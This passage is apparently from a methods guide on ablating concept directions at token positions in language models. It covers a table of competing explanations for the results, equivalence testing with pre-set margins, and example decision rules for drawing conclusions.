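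If W is small for every readout, the model may not need the word for this question. The researcher can check that the ablation works by asking a question that does require the word. If the ablation does a lot of damage there, its lack of effect on the original question is more convincing.

### What each explanation predicts

These predictions assume that the intact model answers correctly and that the doses are matched. "More positions" means ablating increasingly large random sets of positions, including mentions.

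| Explanation | Unrelated direction | Unrelated question | More positions | Everywhere except the mentions | Before the first mention | Further check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic damage | Similar loss | Similar loss | Loss grows from the start | Large loss | Often a loss | Measure the dose at the controls |
| Every piece needed | Small loss | Small loss | Loss rises quickly, then levels off | Large loss | Little or none | Separate losses exceed the joint loss |
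| Redundant copies | Small loss | Small loss | Flat, then steep | Small loss | Little or none | Ablate the mentions first, then look for backups |
| Self-repair | Small loss | Small loss | Depends on how much the model can repair | Often a small loss | Little or none | Hold the responding heads fixed |
| Wrong direction | Small loss | Small loss | Flat | Small loss | Little or none | Replacing the word does great damage |
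| Insensitive readout | Small loss | Small loss | Flat | Small loss | Little or none | Another readout changes |
| Concept not needed | Small loss | Small loss | Flat | Small loss | Little or none | A question that needs the concept shows a loss |

More than one explanation can be true at once. If a model has spare copies and also repairs part of the damage, the curve would rise even later than with redundancy alone.

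### Why a non-significant difference is not equality

All of this assumes that the losses are about equal, which a non-significant difference doesn't establish. Suppose the loss at the mentions exceeds the loss at random positions by an average of 0.1 nats over 40 prompts, with a standard deviation of 1.2 nats between prompts. The 90% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.22 to 0.42 nats, so the difference isn't significant, but the data are still compatible with a true difference of 0.4 nats.

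An equivalence test assumes that a meaningful difference exists unless the data rule it out. The researcher decides in advance on the smallest difference that would matter, such as the 0.3 nats suggested earlier, and tries to reject differences at least that large in either direction. With a 5% threshold for each direction, the result passes if the whole 90% interval lies between −0.3 and 0.3. The result from 40 prompts fails. With 160 prompts and the same mean and standard deviation, the interval would run from −0.06 to 0.26, which passes.

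Dawlah and colleagues set similar rules in advance for their steering experiment. They measured effects with Cohen's d, the mean effect divided by its standard deviation, and counted 0.5 or more as meaningful. Each result fell into one of four classes:

- **Positive:** the effect is significant, meaningful, larger than the controls' and consistent across at least two of three sentence constructions.
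- **Indistinguishable from controls:** the effect is significant but lies within the range of the middle 95% of control results.
- **Clean negative:** the effect is not significant, and the confidence interval for d is narrower than 1.0.
- **Uninterpretable:** the push was too weak to change the readout by a set minimum, or did not change it more than the strongest control did.

The last class is especially useful because it keeps a failed intervention from being counted as evidence of no effect. The steering results for all three models were indistinguishable from controls, but a separate check of the editing method failed in every model, and Dawlah and colleagues acknowledge that the edit may have been too weak.

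Their rule counts a result as a clean negative if the interval is narrower than 1.0 and includes zero. This is not quite an equivalence test, because an interval from −0.2 to 0.7 passes even though it includes effects that they would call meaningful. The problem hardly matters with their 600 groups of sentences, since the interval would be less than 0.2 wide. With 20 prompts, the interval would be about 0.9 wide, which is narrow enough to pass but often could not exclude an effect of 0.5. Requiring the whole interval to lie between −0.5 and 0.5 is safer.

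For positions, the rules might look like this. The thresholds are only examples, and the researcher should fix them before running the ablations.

| Result over all prompts | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Removing the direction everywhere costs less than 1 nat | The experiment cannot compare positions |
| The interval for own minus random lies entirely above 0.3 | Site-specific |
| The interval lies within ±0.3, and both losses are at least 1 nat | Site-general with large effects, so test for generic damage |
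| The interval lies within ±0.3, and both losses are below 1 nat | Site-general with small effects, so test for redundancy and self-repair |
| The interval lies entirely below −0.3 | The controls matter more, so check what they contain |
| The interval crosses 0.3 or −0.3 | Undecided, so use more prompts |

The first rule is necessary because two tiny losses will always pass an equivalence test with a margin of 0.3 nats. Losses of 0.1 nats at the mentions and 0.05 at random pairs would count as equivalent even if the direction had nothing to do with violins. If removing the same direction everywhere produces a loss of 2.6 nats, then the answer depends on the direction, but the model can do without it at any two of those positions, perhaps because other copies remain or because the information has already reached the final position.
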